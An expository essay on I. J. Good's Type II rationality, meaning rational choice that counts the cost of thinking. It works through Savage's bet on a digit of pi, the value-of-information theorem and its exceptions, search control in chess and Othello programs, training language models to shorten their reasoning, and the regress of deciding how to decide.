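# Good's Type II rationality: choosing rationally given the cost of thinking

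## Good's two types of rationality and a bet on a digit of pi

Type II rationality is a standard for choosing well that takes the cost of thinking into account. It comes from Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking and later taught at Virginia Polytechnic Institute. In a review of *Good Thinking*, a collection of Good's papers, Satzer (2010) calls him a polymath and "a moderate and a compromiser" in the dispute between Bayesian statisticians, who assign probabilities to hypotheses, and their opponents.

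Both of Good's types start from expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 3 if utility equals money. An agent with Type I rationality maximizes expected utility without counting the cost of thinking. An agent with Type II rationality maximizes it after allowing for that cost, which may be time, effort, fees or an opportunity lost in the meantime. A shopper who spends an hour finding the cheapest salt and saves ten pence does well by the Type I standard but badly by the Type II standard, because the saving is worth less than the hour.

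### Good's wording and its dates

In *46656 Varieties of Bayesians*, a 1971 letter to *The American Statistician*, Good defined Type II rationality as "the recommendation to maximize expected utility allowing for the cost of theorizing". Theorizing includes the effort of choosing a model and settling on a probability, as well as arithmetic. Good added that people can revise their judgments, and that the best they can reach is "consistency of mature judgments". Writers on computing usually quote a 1995 paraphrase of the definition by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, which refers to deliberation costs.

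The letter credits this definition to *How Rational Should a Manager be?*, an article Good wrote for managers in 1962. The name goes back to that article, whose abstract uses rationality of "types I and II" to define degrees of rationality. The idea may be older in some looser form. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992), which began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, discusses Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions. Wald's theory includes a penalty for making observations, and adding one for thinking would be a small extension. But Good did not cite the lecture when he defined Type II rationality in 1971.

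In "Twenty-seven Principles of Rationality" (1971), Good later ranked the Type II principle above the ordinary one and remarked that it threatens conventional logic because it brings in time. A 1977 paper on computer chess gives a rule for when to stop analysing a position and returns to the underlying theory in Appendix A. The threat to logic is easiest to see in a case that another statistician had published in between.

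### Savage's remote digit

Leonard Savage gave expected utility its standard axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In a 1967 article on the theory's difficulties, he imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a person who complied fully with the theory would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that the attempt would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to this fear of regress the same year.

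Suppose the prize is 10 for naming the correct digit and nothing otherwise. The bettor has no clue, so each of the ten digits has probability 1/10 and a guess has an expected value of 1. A computation that is sure to deliver the digit is worth 10 minus its cost, c. Computing beats guessing when 10 − c is greater than 1, that is, when c is less than 9. The value of information in this bet is therefore 9, the amount by which learning the digit is expected to improve the choice before the cost of learning it is subtracted. The bettor should compute at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 6, but guess at a cost of 12, since computing would then lose her 2.

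The threshold falls if the computation is less reliable or less informative. If it gives the right digit only nine times in ten, computing is worth 9 − c, so she should do it only if c is below 8. A shortcut that showed only whether the digit is odd or even would leave five candidates and raise the worth of a guess from 1 to 2, so she should use it only if its cost is below 1.

The usual axioms of probability don't allow this calculation, so they can't produce the threshold of 9. They give probability 1 to every logical truth and to every logical consequence of what a person already knows for certain. Suppose the digit is 7. "The digit is 7" follows from the definition of pi, so an agent who satisfies the axioms gives it probability 1 and gives the other nine digits 0. For that agent, naming 7 at once is worth 10 and computing first is worth 10 − c, so computing is a waste if it costs anything.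 The real bettor, who gives each digit 1/10, violates the axioms before she makes any choice.

Good's remedy was dynamic probability, his term for a probability that can change through thought or calculation, without new empirical data. It requires a small change to an ordinary axiom, which gives any two logically equivalent propositions the same probability. Good applied this only to propositions that the thinker has already seen to be equivalent. Before computing the digit, she has not seen that "the digit is 7" is a truth of arithmetic, so she can give it a probability of 1/10. Once she has computed it, the probability becomes 1. Every probability therefore depends on how far someone has got with her thinking at the time.

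That weaker axiom does not settle which probabilities are sensible for mathematics that nobody has worked out yet. Logical induction is a later formal answer. *Logical uncertainty and logical induction* (2016) explains that the method takes in a process that slowly produces proofs, and assigns probabilities to statements the process has not yet reached. In time, it gives high probability to true statements long before anyone proves them. So probabilities can change through proof alone and still meet a demanding standard. But the guarantee concerns the long run, so it is of limited help to a bettor who has an afternoon to name one digit.

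### Why not simply name the right digit?

There is an objection to computing that does not depend on pi. Whatever the bettor says after her computation, she could have said at once and saved the expense. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz turned this into a proof. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, imagines an agent who can go Left, go Right, or Calculate, which means working out the two expected utilities and then taking the better option. The world is either Bright or Dark, and the payoffs of Left and Right depend on which. Calculating changes nothing about those payoffs except to take off a cost, here a fixed c. Let q be the agent's probability that the calculation will come out for Left. If the result of the calculation is independent of whether the world is Bright or Dark, then

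EU(Calculate) = q × EU(Left) + (1 − q) × EU(Right) − c.

An average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger of them. Subtracting c therefore makes Calculate worse than at least one of the direct options, so it is never the best choice.

In Savage's bet, the weak point is independence, because the payoff depends on the digit and the result of the computation always matches it. By the bettor's dynamic probabilities, each of the ten direct answers, such as "name 7", is worth 1, while "name whatever the computation yields" is worth 10 − c. One of the direct answers is the winning one, but she cannot choose it just by deciding to name the correct digit.

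Schwarz comes close to this reply. He observes that an agent who fully satisfies the Bayesian axioms never calculates anything, because she already knows every result, so people who wonder whether to calculate have already departed from that ideal. The harder problem he raises is that once an agent's probabilities violate the usual axioms, it is no longer clear that she should maximize expected utility. Savage's argument for maximizing relied on those axioms, and dynamic probability gives one of them up. Good's proposal therefore gives the right answer about the digit, but part of its justification is missing. It is a recommendation, as Good defined it, and its support comes mostly from cases like this one, where ignoring the cost of thinking leads to absurd advice.

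### When information is free

If the computation cost nothing, the bettor should run it. In 1967 Good proved, more generally, that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Skyrms gives a compact version of the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let g(k, j) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases in which an observation has result k.

- Choosing now is worth max_j Σ_k g(k, j), and looking first is worth Σ_k max_j g(k, j).
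- For each result k, the act that is best given k contributes at least as much as the act that is best overall, so the second sum is at least as large as the first.

Looking is strictly better unless a single act is best for every result. In Savage's bet, each digit has probability 1/10 and the prize is 10, so g(k, j) is 1 when the digit named is the true one and 0 otherwise. Summed over the ten possible results, the best single answer gives 1 and choosing the best answer for each result gives 10, which accounts for the difference of 9 found earlier.

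Good claimed little originality for the theorem, and Skyrms finds earlier versions in Savage's book and in a manuscript that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Good used the theorem to defend the rule that one should use all the evidence one has. He added the condition, which Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, that "the cost of collecting and using this evidence, although positive, can be ignored". Even free evidence takes time to read, and when that time is valuable, the question is again one of Type II rationality.

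An observation brings in new data and a computation does not, so extending the theorem to thinking takes a further argument, which Skyrms supplies. Suppose the bettor trusts her own thinking, meaning that her present probability for a proposition, conditional on thinking leading her to probability p for it, is p. Her present probability is then the average of the probabilities she may end up with, weighted by their chances. For the digit 7, she will end up at 1 with chance 1/10 and at 0 with chance 9/10, which averages to 1/10. Plotted against probability, the expected utility of the best available act follows the highest of several straight lines, so the curve never bends downward. The average height of points on such a curve is never less than the curve's height at the average probability. Free thinking, like free observation, therefore cannot lower her expected utility. The result does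 not apply to someone who expects to grow more muddled the longer she thinks, so it gives her no reason to continue.

The theorem needs several other things to hold:

- The observation costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunity.
- Making it leaves the relevant facts as they were. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it.
- The agent is certain that she will update by the Bayesian rule (each new probability is the old one conditional on the evidence), will keep the same preferences, and will then choose the best act.
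- She values acts by Savage's kind of expected utility, in which the probabilities of the states of the world do not vary with the act.
- The possible results exclude one another, and she can tell which of them she has received.
- She has a single exact probability for every relevant proposition.

Philosophers have built a counterexample for nearly every line. Evidential decision theory, for instance, values an act by the probabilities conditional on performing it, so an act can count as good or bad news about facts it does not cause. Skyrms tests it on a version of Newcomb's problem. A good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible thousand behind. The agent may now look inside before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. An evidential decision theorist turns down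 the free look because she reasons that after looking she would take both boxes, whatever she saw, and that this would be evidence that the closed box is empty.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* attacks the assumption that people can tell what evidence they have. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions, which a glance can place only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those three are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is odd. Likewise, it favours "odd" when the truth is even. An agent is then offered two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar on odd and the other a dollar on even. Before looking, she should value each at 50 cents and decline both. After looking, she values the wrong one at about 67 cents, buys it, and is certain to lose 60 cents. One objection is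 that she would know which three positions remained and could work out that the hand is at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow answer that nobody learns anything so exact from a glance. They add that they do not need to win this dispute, since a supposed platitude should not depend on it.

Learning something can also leave a person worse off because of how other people respond. Wheeler describes a game from the economist Martin Osborne in which two players each receive 2 if neither knows the state of the world. If one learns the state and the other knows that she has learned it, the other changes strategy, and the informed player gets at most 1.5.

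The exception most relevant to Good concerns exact probabilities, which he did not think people generally had. In 1962 he urged managers to judge whether one thing is more probable than another, and such inequalities often narrow a probability only to an interval. Wheeler gives the example of a ticket worth 100 euros if Germany wins the next World Cup. He would pay at most 10 euros for it and sell it for no less than 90, which gives a lower probability of 0.1 and an upper probability of 0.9.

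Intervals can widen when information arrives, an effect that statisticians call dilation. Suppose a bettor has the same interval, 0.1 to 0.9, for the probability that a certain used car is a lemon. A mechanic who knows whether it is one tosses a fair coin out of her sight. He offers to tell her only whether the coin matches the car, with heads matching a lemon and tails matching a sound car. If they match, heads is as probable as a lemon, and if they don't, heads is as probable as a sound car. Either report therefore changes her probability of heads from exactly one half to the interval 0.1 to 0.9. Now suppose she can buy a ticket for 45 that pays 100 on heads. Before the report, the ticket is worth 50 to her, so she expects to gain 5 by buying it. After the report, if she is cautious and uses the lowest probability, it is worth only 10 and she refuses it. Because she can foresee this, she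 would rather not hear the report, even though it is free.

According to Ahmed and Salow, Good himself raised the worry about imprecise probabilities in 1974, crediting it to Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld. His 1971 letter already contained a partial solution. In it he sided with those who hold that judgments are only partly ordered but who often assume sharp numbers for simplicity, and he tied that habit to Type II rationality. A bettor who settles on one number for the car keeps the protection of the theorem, but she assumes a precision she does not really have. Good accepts this because working with the whole interval takes more effort.

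### Convenient statistics, and options that are good enough

Good defended much of statistical practice in the same way. A strict Bayesian starts with probabilities for the hypotheses and revises them using the data. This can take a lot of work, and the starting probabilities are hard to choose. Non-Bayesian methods avoid that work. A significance test, for example, measures how often chance alone would produce data at least as extreme as those observed, and needs no starting probability for the hypothesis. If the full Bayesian analysis would make a decision worth 2 more but take up statistician's time worth 5, the quick test is the better choice under Type II rationality, just as guessing is better when the digit would cost 12 to compute.

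The letter calls this the Bayes/non-Bayes compromise. It sorts Bayesians by eleven questions with two, three or four answers each, which multiply out to 46,656 kinds, more than there were professional statisticians to fill them. On the question of method Good chose the answer that permits non-Bayesian techniques so long as the axioms of intuitive probability "are not seen to be contradicted". As with dynamic probability, the weight falls on what someone has seen. A statistician may use a convenient method whose hidden inconsistencies she has not come across, but once she notices a contradiction, convenience no longer excuses it. Critics could fairly call this lenient, since a person who never checks will never notice. Good's standard does put some limit on that, because skipping a check is rational only when the check would cost more than the mistakes it is likely to catch. (The letter also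 mentions "Type II maximum likelihood", a technique that came out of the compromise. The numeral there counts levels of probability distributions and has nothing to do with the cost of thinking.)

Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist, responded to the same human limits in the 1950s by giving up maximization. His decision-makers satisfice, which the encyclopedia article *Bounded rationality* describes as choosing an option that meets their criteria for adequacy without a full analysis of costs and benefits. A satisficer who is content with an expected gain of 1 will guess Savage's digit whether the computation costs 12 or only 2, and in the second case she passes up a further 7. A Type II bettor would compute in that case, but she first needs some estimate of the computation's cost and benefit, which the satisficer does not need. A satisficing rule can still be rational by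 Good's standard when taking the first adequate option leaves a person better off, net of effort, than comparing all the options.

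## When to stop analysing: chess programs and language models

Good worked out how to estimate the benefit of further thought in chess, where little else is uncertain. Both players see the whole board, and the rules determine whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss under best play, so the right move follows from what a player already knows, just as each digit of pi follows from pi's definition. But finding that move takes time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe a chess program that is sure to find the right move eventually but may take 10^50 times too long. A tournament player's clock runs while she thinks, so each minute she uses on one move leaves a minute less for the others.

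Suppose a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A player's value for a position is the average of these results, weighted by her dynamic probabilities. She may value a position at 0.60, then notice a threat ten seconds later and value it at 0.35, although no piece has moved.

### Good's rule

Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program should search where it expects the search to improve its play. The rule in his 1977 paper has four steps:

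1. Take a position s that could arise later in the game, and estimate its utility.
2. Estimate how far one more unit of analysis, say a second, would move that figure in either direction. The expected absolute change is the agitation of s.
3. Multiply the agitation by the probability that the game will reach s.
4. Continue analysing s if the product is above a threshold.

Agitation is high in the middle of an exchange of queens. If a program stops analysing after taking the opponent's queen but before the opponent takes back, its evaluation will put it far ahead, and one more step of analysis will correct the error. The rule uses the absolute change in the evaluation because expected rises and falls cancel out for a player who trusts her own thinking.

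Suppose the threshold is 0.01. If a position has an agitation of 0.2 and the game will reach it with probability 0.1, it scores 0.02, so the program keeps analysing it. A position with an agitation of 0.4 but a probability of only 0.01 scores 0.004, so the program doesn't analyse it further. The threshold represents the cost of a second's thought, so it should rise when the player is short of time.

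Russell and Subramanian judge this procedure nearly practical but far from optimal. As they read Type II rationality, the ideal program would carry out the sequence of steps that leads to the best move in the time available. Finding that sequence could take far more work than choosing a move, and Good's rule is a substitute that takes little computation.

### Will the analysis change the move?

A player can revise her opinion of a position a great deal and still make the same move. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, therefore measured a step of search by its effect on the choice. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action from one more step, minus the cost of that step:

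value of computation = expected utility of the best move after the step − expected utility of the best move now − cost of the step.

The program takes the step with the highest value and repeats this until no step has a positive value. It then makes the move that looks best. Frank's survey of such methods, *Rational partial state-graph search*, calls this the first principled criterion for ending a search, although Good's threshold was arguably an earlier one.

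Here is a choice among three moves, in which the player can spend one more step on B or on C.

| Move | Worth now | Worth after analysis | Agitation | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | not analysed | – | – |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 (chance 0.2) or 0.4375 (chance 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 or 0.10 (chance 0.5 each) | 0.20 | 0 |

C has twice the agitation of B, but even a good result from analysing C would leave it at 0.50, below A, so the player would choose A whatever the analysis showed. Analysing B gives her a 0.2 chance of finding that it is worth 0.75, which is 0.15 more than A's 0.60, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. She should analyse B if the time it takes is worth less than 0.03 to her, and otherwise play A at once.

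If she went by agitation alone, she would analyse C. Weighting agitation by the probability of reaching the position, as Good does, can correct this. Suppose she thinks she will play A with probability 0.76, B with 0.20 and C with 0.04. Then B scores 0.02 and C scores 0.008, so with a threshold of 0.01 she analyses only B. But the correction depends on those probabilities, and if she thought C more than half as likely as B, C would score higher.

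The weighting also creates a new problem, because it favours the move she already intends to make. Suppose a further step on A would change its worth to 0.68 or 0.52, with equal chance. Its agitation is 0.08, and multiplying by 0.76 gives about 0.06, three times the score for B. Yet A would still be the best move after either result, so the step is worth nothing to the present choice. Analysing A would be useful only if it might drop below 0.50, the worth of the runner-up. (The work could still save time on a later move, which neither calculation counts.)

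### The cost of looking one step ahead

Russell and Wefald needed a shortcut of their own, the single-step assumption, which values each computation as if it were the last one before the move. They showed in the same paper that this is "untenable in general", and a small change to the example shows why. Suppose the first step on B would bring it to 0.58 or 0.42, with equal chance. Neither figure beats A's 0.60, so the single-step calculation gives the step no value, and the program stops. But suppose a second step from 0.58 would lead to 0.74 or 0.42, again with equal chance. Together, the two steps offer a one-in-four chance of gaining 0.14, which is worth 0.035. If each step costs 0.01, and the program takes the second only after a good result from the first, the average cost is 0.015. By stopping, the program gives up an average net gain of 0.02.

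Good's rule does better here. The first step on B has an agitation of 0.08, and multiplying this by the same 0.20 probability of reaching B gives a score of 0.016, which is enough to continue. So a program that uses agitation can waste time on analysis that will never matter, while one that uses the single-step calculation can miss steps that matter only in combination.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that, when every step carries the same penalty, the best possible policy continues whenever the single-step rule recommends another computation. That second error can therefore make the rule stop too early but never too late.

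They also found that a program may be right to do computation that costs more than the decision is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The program can simulate the uncertain option at a small cost per trial. After ten successes and ten failures, the two possible rates are again equally likely. If the first trial was worth its cost, so is the twenty-first, and a long run of balanced results can make the total cost very large. The average cost is still limited by the value of perfect information. Here, knowing the true rate would raise the chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3 half the time, a gain of 1/6, so an optimal program's average cost is at most 1/12.

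### Fewer positions in Othello

Russell and Wefald tested their program, MGSS\*, at the board game Othello against a program that used alpha-beta search. This standard method looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the result. Both programs used the same formula to evaluate positions. The 1989 paper reports that MGSS\* "soundly beats" alpha-beta while examining significantly fewer positions. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, cites the pair's 1991 work as showing that MGSS\* was thirteen times as efficient.

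Russell gave detailed figures for an improved version, MGSS2, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a 1990 conference paper. MGSS\* had to generate every reply to a position in one step, whereas MGSS2 could look at one reply and then decide whether another was worth the computation. MGSS2 and an alpha-beta program looking two moves deep won eight games each, with MGSS2 examining 9,280 positions and alpha-beta 44,866. Against alpha-beta at depth six, MGSS2 won six games and lost two, examining 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4,640,323, or about one-sixtieth as many.

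The win counts are weak evidence of relative strength, because there were few games and Russell had adjusted the cost of time at each depth so that his program would play at least as well as its opponent. The saving in positions is much more striking. But Frank points out that examining fewer positions does not necessarily take less time, since the program must also work out which position to examine next. For MGSS\*, running time grew faster than the number of positions searched. A Type II comparison would have to count the time spent choosing positions, which the Othello figures leave out.

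Many Go programs later used a different method, UCT, to choose which moves to simulate. It comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where a gambler pays for every pull and so has reason to avoid machines that look poor. Hay and colleagues observe that simulating a poor move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and that the slot-machine theory has no point at which the gambler stops and acts. Their own selection rules, which estimate the value of computation, did better in Go than the slot-machine rules.

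### Teaching a language model to think less

A similar choice now arises with language models, many of which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computing time. A long chain may help a model solve a hard mathematics problem, but it is mostly wasted on a question the model could have answered immediately.

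De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used the value of computation to train models to tell these cases apart. For a question x with correct answer y, their method, RaM, scores a chain of reasoning z by

R = log P(y given x and z) − log P(y given x) − γ × (number of tokens in z).

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The last term penalises length, with γ as the penalty per token. For each training question, the model writes four chains. The researchers keep those that score above the average for that question, train the model on them, and repeat the process for five rounds.

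The experiments used two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and 4,096 training questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The comparison method, STaR, trains a model on chains of reasoning that reach the right answer and does not penalise length. The table gives average results on test questions of the same four kinds and on MMLU-CF, a broad exam not used in training.

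| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Accuracy on MMLU-CF | Tokens on MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | STaR | 47.4 | 223 | 27.0 | 151 |
| 3 billion | RaM | 50.1 | 171 | 29.5 | 96 |
| 8 billion | STaR | 61.9 | 215 | 40.2 | 154 |
| 8 billion | RaM | 63.5 | 146 | 36.4 | 111 |

On the familiar kinds of question, RaM saved 23 to 32 per cent of the tokens. Its small gains in accuracy are within the margins of error, so the safest reading is that accuracy held steady. On MMLU-CF, the larger model scored 3.8 points lower with RaM, which is at the edge of the margin of error. If a point means one right answer in a hundred, that model lost almost four right answers and saved 4,300 tokens. Whether the saving was worthwhile depends on the value of a right answer.

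A shorter average could mean that the model reasons less on every question. To check, the researchers separated the questions that the untrained model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. After RaM training, the smaller model's chains were 50 per cent shorter on the easy questions than on the hard ones, compared with 34 per cent after STaR. For the larger model, the figure was 36 per cent with either method. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) cites the work as evidence that training on the value of computation can make a model adapt its reasoning to the problem. The smaller model's results support that claim, but in the larger model RaM shortened the chains without adapting their length to difficulty any more than STaR did.

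The smaller model's chains shrank most on questions that called for recalling facts and least in subjects such as physics and engineering. This fits a review of more than a hundred papers, cited by De Sabbata and colleagues, which found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. They also cite evidence that unnecessary reasoning can make answers worse. When it does, further reasoning would be a mistake even if it took no time or computation, because the model fails the condition in Skyrms's argument that a thinker can trust where her thinking will lead.

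Other work from 2025 discourages long reasoning more directly. Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette rewarded models for answers that a program could check and subtracted a penalty for length. De Sabbata and colleagues report that this shortened the reasoning of models that had already learned to think at length about mathematics. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 instead let the user set a limit on reasoning, so the user had to judge how much thought a question deserved.

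### Does a price per token make a model rational?

A Type II agent should apply the same penalty to every token if each takes the same amount of money and time, but the size of the penalty has to reflect that money and time. De Sabbata and colleagues set γ at 0.1 to bring the penalties and the rewards to a similar scale. This is a sensible way to make training work, but the value isn't based on the money or time a token takes.

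Their selection procedure also leaves out the decision whether to reason at all. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.2 for the correct answer. One chain raises it to 0.6 in 40 tokens, and another raises it to 0.9 in 60. With natural logarithms, the scores are about −2.9 and −4.5. Both are negative, so on these figures the model should answer without reasoning. But if these were the only two chains, training would keep the shorter one, because its score is above their average. The probability of answering correctly without reasoning is the same for every chain written for a question, so it cancels out when chains are compared. The model therefore learns which chains are better than others, but it learns to skip reasoning only to the extent that its samples include very short chains.

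The score also differs from the value of computation because it can reward thinking that doesn't change the choice. A chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9 earns a reward, even though a model that always gives its most probable answer would have been right without it. Agitation also counts changes of opinion that don't affect the choice, but unlike agitation, RaM rewards movement towards the correct answer and penalizes movement away from it.

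The largest gap concerns how much a correct answer matters. Suppose 100 more tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.95, with a total penalty of 0.10 for using them. For a quiz question worth 1, the expected gain is 0.05, which is less than the penalty, so the model should stop. For a calculation worth 1,000 to the person who needs it, the expected gain is 50, so the model should continue. Training that treats every question as equally important gives the model no reason to treat these two differently. The penalty per token can stay fixed only if the reward for a correct answer rises with its importance. A model that uses outside tools would also need a penalty for using them, as De Sabbata and colleagues acknowledge.

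A fixed penalty on length therefore approximates Type II rationality, and how well it does so depends on the size of the penalty and on how much the stakes vary. It has one practical advantage over MGSS\*. The Othello program had to keep estimating the value of its next step while the game clock was running. A model trained with RaM makes no such calculation when it answers a question, because it learned the trade-off during training.

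## Exact calculation or simulation: does deciding how to decide ever end?

By Good's standard, an Othello program should estimate the value of its next step only if the estimate is worth the time it takes, but finding out whether it is takes more time. This leads to the regress problem, in which an agent who must choose rationally how to think must also choose rationally how to think about that choice, and so on without end.

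Savage raised the problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. He thought it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act a person must decide on, but suspected that any attempt to do this formally would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". Icard finds the same worry in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who asked in 1949 whether a hero who reflects intelligently on how to act must first reflect on how best to reflect.

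The problem doesn't arise under Type I rationality, because an agent whose thinking takes no time or effort has no reason to limit it. Under Good's principle, the agent has to decide whether a calculation is worth the time and effort, and making that decision also takes time and effort.

### Ten minutes with a pencil

Hacking answered Savage in 1967 with an example from scientific computing. A scientist needs a quantity that she could calculate exactly or estimate by a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many random trials and averages the results. She may spend ten minutes with a pencil choosing between the two methods, and the computer may then run for hours. Hacking allowed her to think about her thinking at as many levels as she likes, provided she ignores the cost of the last level. Practical estimates of cost are accurate only to one or two per cent, so the "cost of meta-thinking gets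 rounded off".

Ten minutes is less than two per cent of a ten-hour job, but more than eight per cent of a two-hour one. Icard asks how anyone can know that the time spent choosing a method is short enough to ignore, and works through a case in which the choice takes an hour.

A scientist must report whether a road will be icy, so that the authorities can decide whether to spread chemicals that harm the environment. The probability of ice is 0.5. A correct warning is worth 15 and a false one −20. A correct all-clear is worth 10, and an all-clear on an icy road −25. If she has to guess, she should give a warning, which is worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5, against −7.5 for an all-clear. She can also try to learn more:

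- She can attempt an exact calculation, at a cost of 2.5. It has a 0.4 chance of finishing, and its answer is then right nine times in ten.
- She can run a simulation, also at a cost of 2.5. It always gives an answer, which is right three times in four.
- She can pay 1 to check whether the exact calculation would finish, then calculate if it would and simulate if it wouldn't.

If a finished calculation points to ice, a warning is worth 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 20 = 11.5. If it points to no ice, an all-clear is worth 6.5. The two answers are equally likely, so a finished calculation is worth 9 on average. The same sums for the simulation give 6.25 and 1.25, which average 3.75.

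| Plan | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Attempt the exact calculation | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × (−2.5) = 2.1 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Simulate | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Check, then calculate or simulate | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3.75 = 5.85 | 3.5 | 2.35 |

These values follow from Icard's probabilities and payoffs, but they differ from the ones he prints. An error in one term of his sum gives simulating a value of −1.125, which would make it worse than attempting the exact calculation. Checking first is the best plan with either set of values.

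If the check were free, that plan would be worth 3.35, which is 2.1 more than simulating straight away. The check is therefore worth doing as long as it costs less than 2.1. This margin is a better guide than Hacking's percentages for deciding when the scientist can ignore a cost. If the check cost 0.1, she would do it whether or not she counted the cost. If it cost 3, ignoring the cost would lead her to choose a plan worth 0.35 over simulating straight away, which is worth 1.25.

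The margin also depends on which plans Icard's scientist has thought of. If the exact calculation fails, she has to guess. If she could run a simulation instead of guessing, attempting the exact calculation first would be worth 1.85, and the check would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 1.5.

Drawing up the table takes time too. The scientist gains 1.10 from it if she would otherwise have simulated, and 4.85 if she would have guessed. She can't know these figures before she draws it up. She could estimate them first, but then she would have to decide whether the estimate was worth making. So the calculation settles whether she should check, but not whether it was worth doing.

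### A rule for the number of samples

Icard also tested whether the benefits of thinking about thinking can outweigh its cost when an agent does it before every decision. His simulated agents chose among acts with payoffs from 0 to 100, which depended on up to five linked variables. They could learn about the variables only by drawing random samples from a probabilistic model. The cost of a sample varied from problem to problem and averaged 1.5. Seven agents each drew a fixed number of samples, from one to nine. An eighth drew 15 samples if each cost less than 0.5, one if each cost more than 2.5, and two, four or nine for costs in between. Icard charged this agent the cost of one extra sample for using the rule.

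Over 100,000 runs, the eighth agent averaged 68.5. The best of the others, which drew two or three samples, averaged 67.4. When Icard deducted nothing for using the rule, the eighth agent averaged 70.6, so the rule would have been worth using at any average deduction below 3.2, or about twice the deduction for a sample.

The rule helped because the cost of a sample varied. If every sample had cost 1.2, the rule would have called for four samples each time, and the agent would have incurred the cost of applying it repeatedly only to get the same answer. Icard also chose the thresholds himself, and the scores leave out the effort this took. That effort is negligible when spread over 100,000 decisions, but a person facing an unfamiliar choice may have no ready-made rule.

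Both of Icard's examples show that one extra level of thinking can be worth the effort. Neither explains why an agent may ignore the levels above it, because Icard fixed the number of levels in advance. The scientist never has to decide whether to compare her plans, and the eighth agent never has to decide whether to use its rule. Hacking's reply would cover every case only if choosing how to think always took much less effort than the thinking itself.

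### When choosing what to think about is the hard part

Deciding how to decide does not always take less computation than the decision itself. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), the computer scientists Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three basic versions of metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop, are NP-hard. This means each is at least as hard as a large family of problems that includes finding the best way to pack a knapsack, and nobody has found a method that solves the knapsack problem quickly in every case.

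One version is about dividing time among several tasks. A newspaper has from midnight to 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities. A program improves a city's routes as it runs, and the company knows exactly how much each amount of running time would save. With five hours, the company can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by giving three hours to one city and two to another. With six hours, it could save 4 by giving all six to the third city, so it can't find the best six-hour schedule by adding an hour to the best five-hour one. The problem is easy if each further hour on a city saves less than the hour before, but many programs need time to set up before they save anything.

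Another version is about which options to evaluate. A robot can dig at one of three sites, or not dig, which is worth 1. One site has a 1/8 chance of gold, worth 5, another has a 1/2 chance of silver, worth 3, and the third has a 1/2 chance of copper, worth 2. An empty hole is worth 0. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units, and the gold and copper tests take two each. It should test for silver first. If there is silver, only gold could be better, so it should test for gold next. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. With many options, choosing where to start is NP-hard even when each option needs only one test with two possible results.

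The last version is about choosing tests to identify a situation. A robot reaches a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but the wrong move destroys the robot, so it should walk away, which is worth 0, unless it is certain what the gap is. If it has time for one test, it should find out whether it is inside a building, because only a staircase could be there. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping an object and listening for it to land. That test alone can never identify the gap, so, as with the two steps of chess analysis, it is useful only because of what can follow it. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that planning such tests is NP-hard even when each situation permits only one answer to each test. In general it is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem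 that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

These results concern the worst cases, and a small problem such as the scientist's four plans takes only minutes. They also assume a fixed limit on thinking instead of assigning it a cost. Conitzer and Sandholm leave the version with costs, which is closest to Good's principle, for later work. They say that they are not arguing against metareasoning, and suggest looking for fast approximate methods. But the results undermine Hacking's reply as a general solution. In the digging problem, each test is trivial but choosing among the tests is hard, so the higher level of deliberation may have the largest cost.

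### A reflex that chooses between thinking and acting

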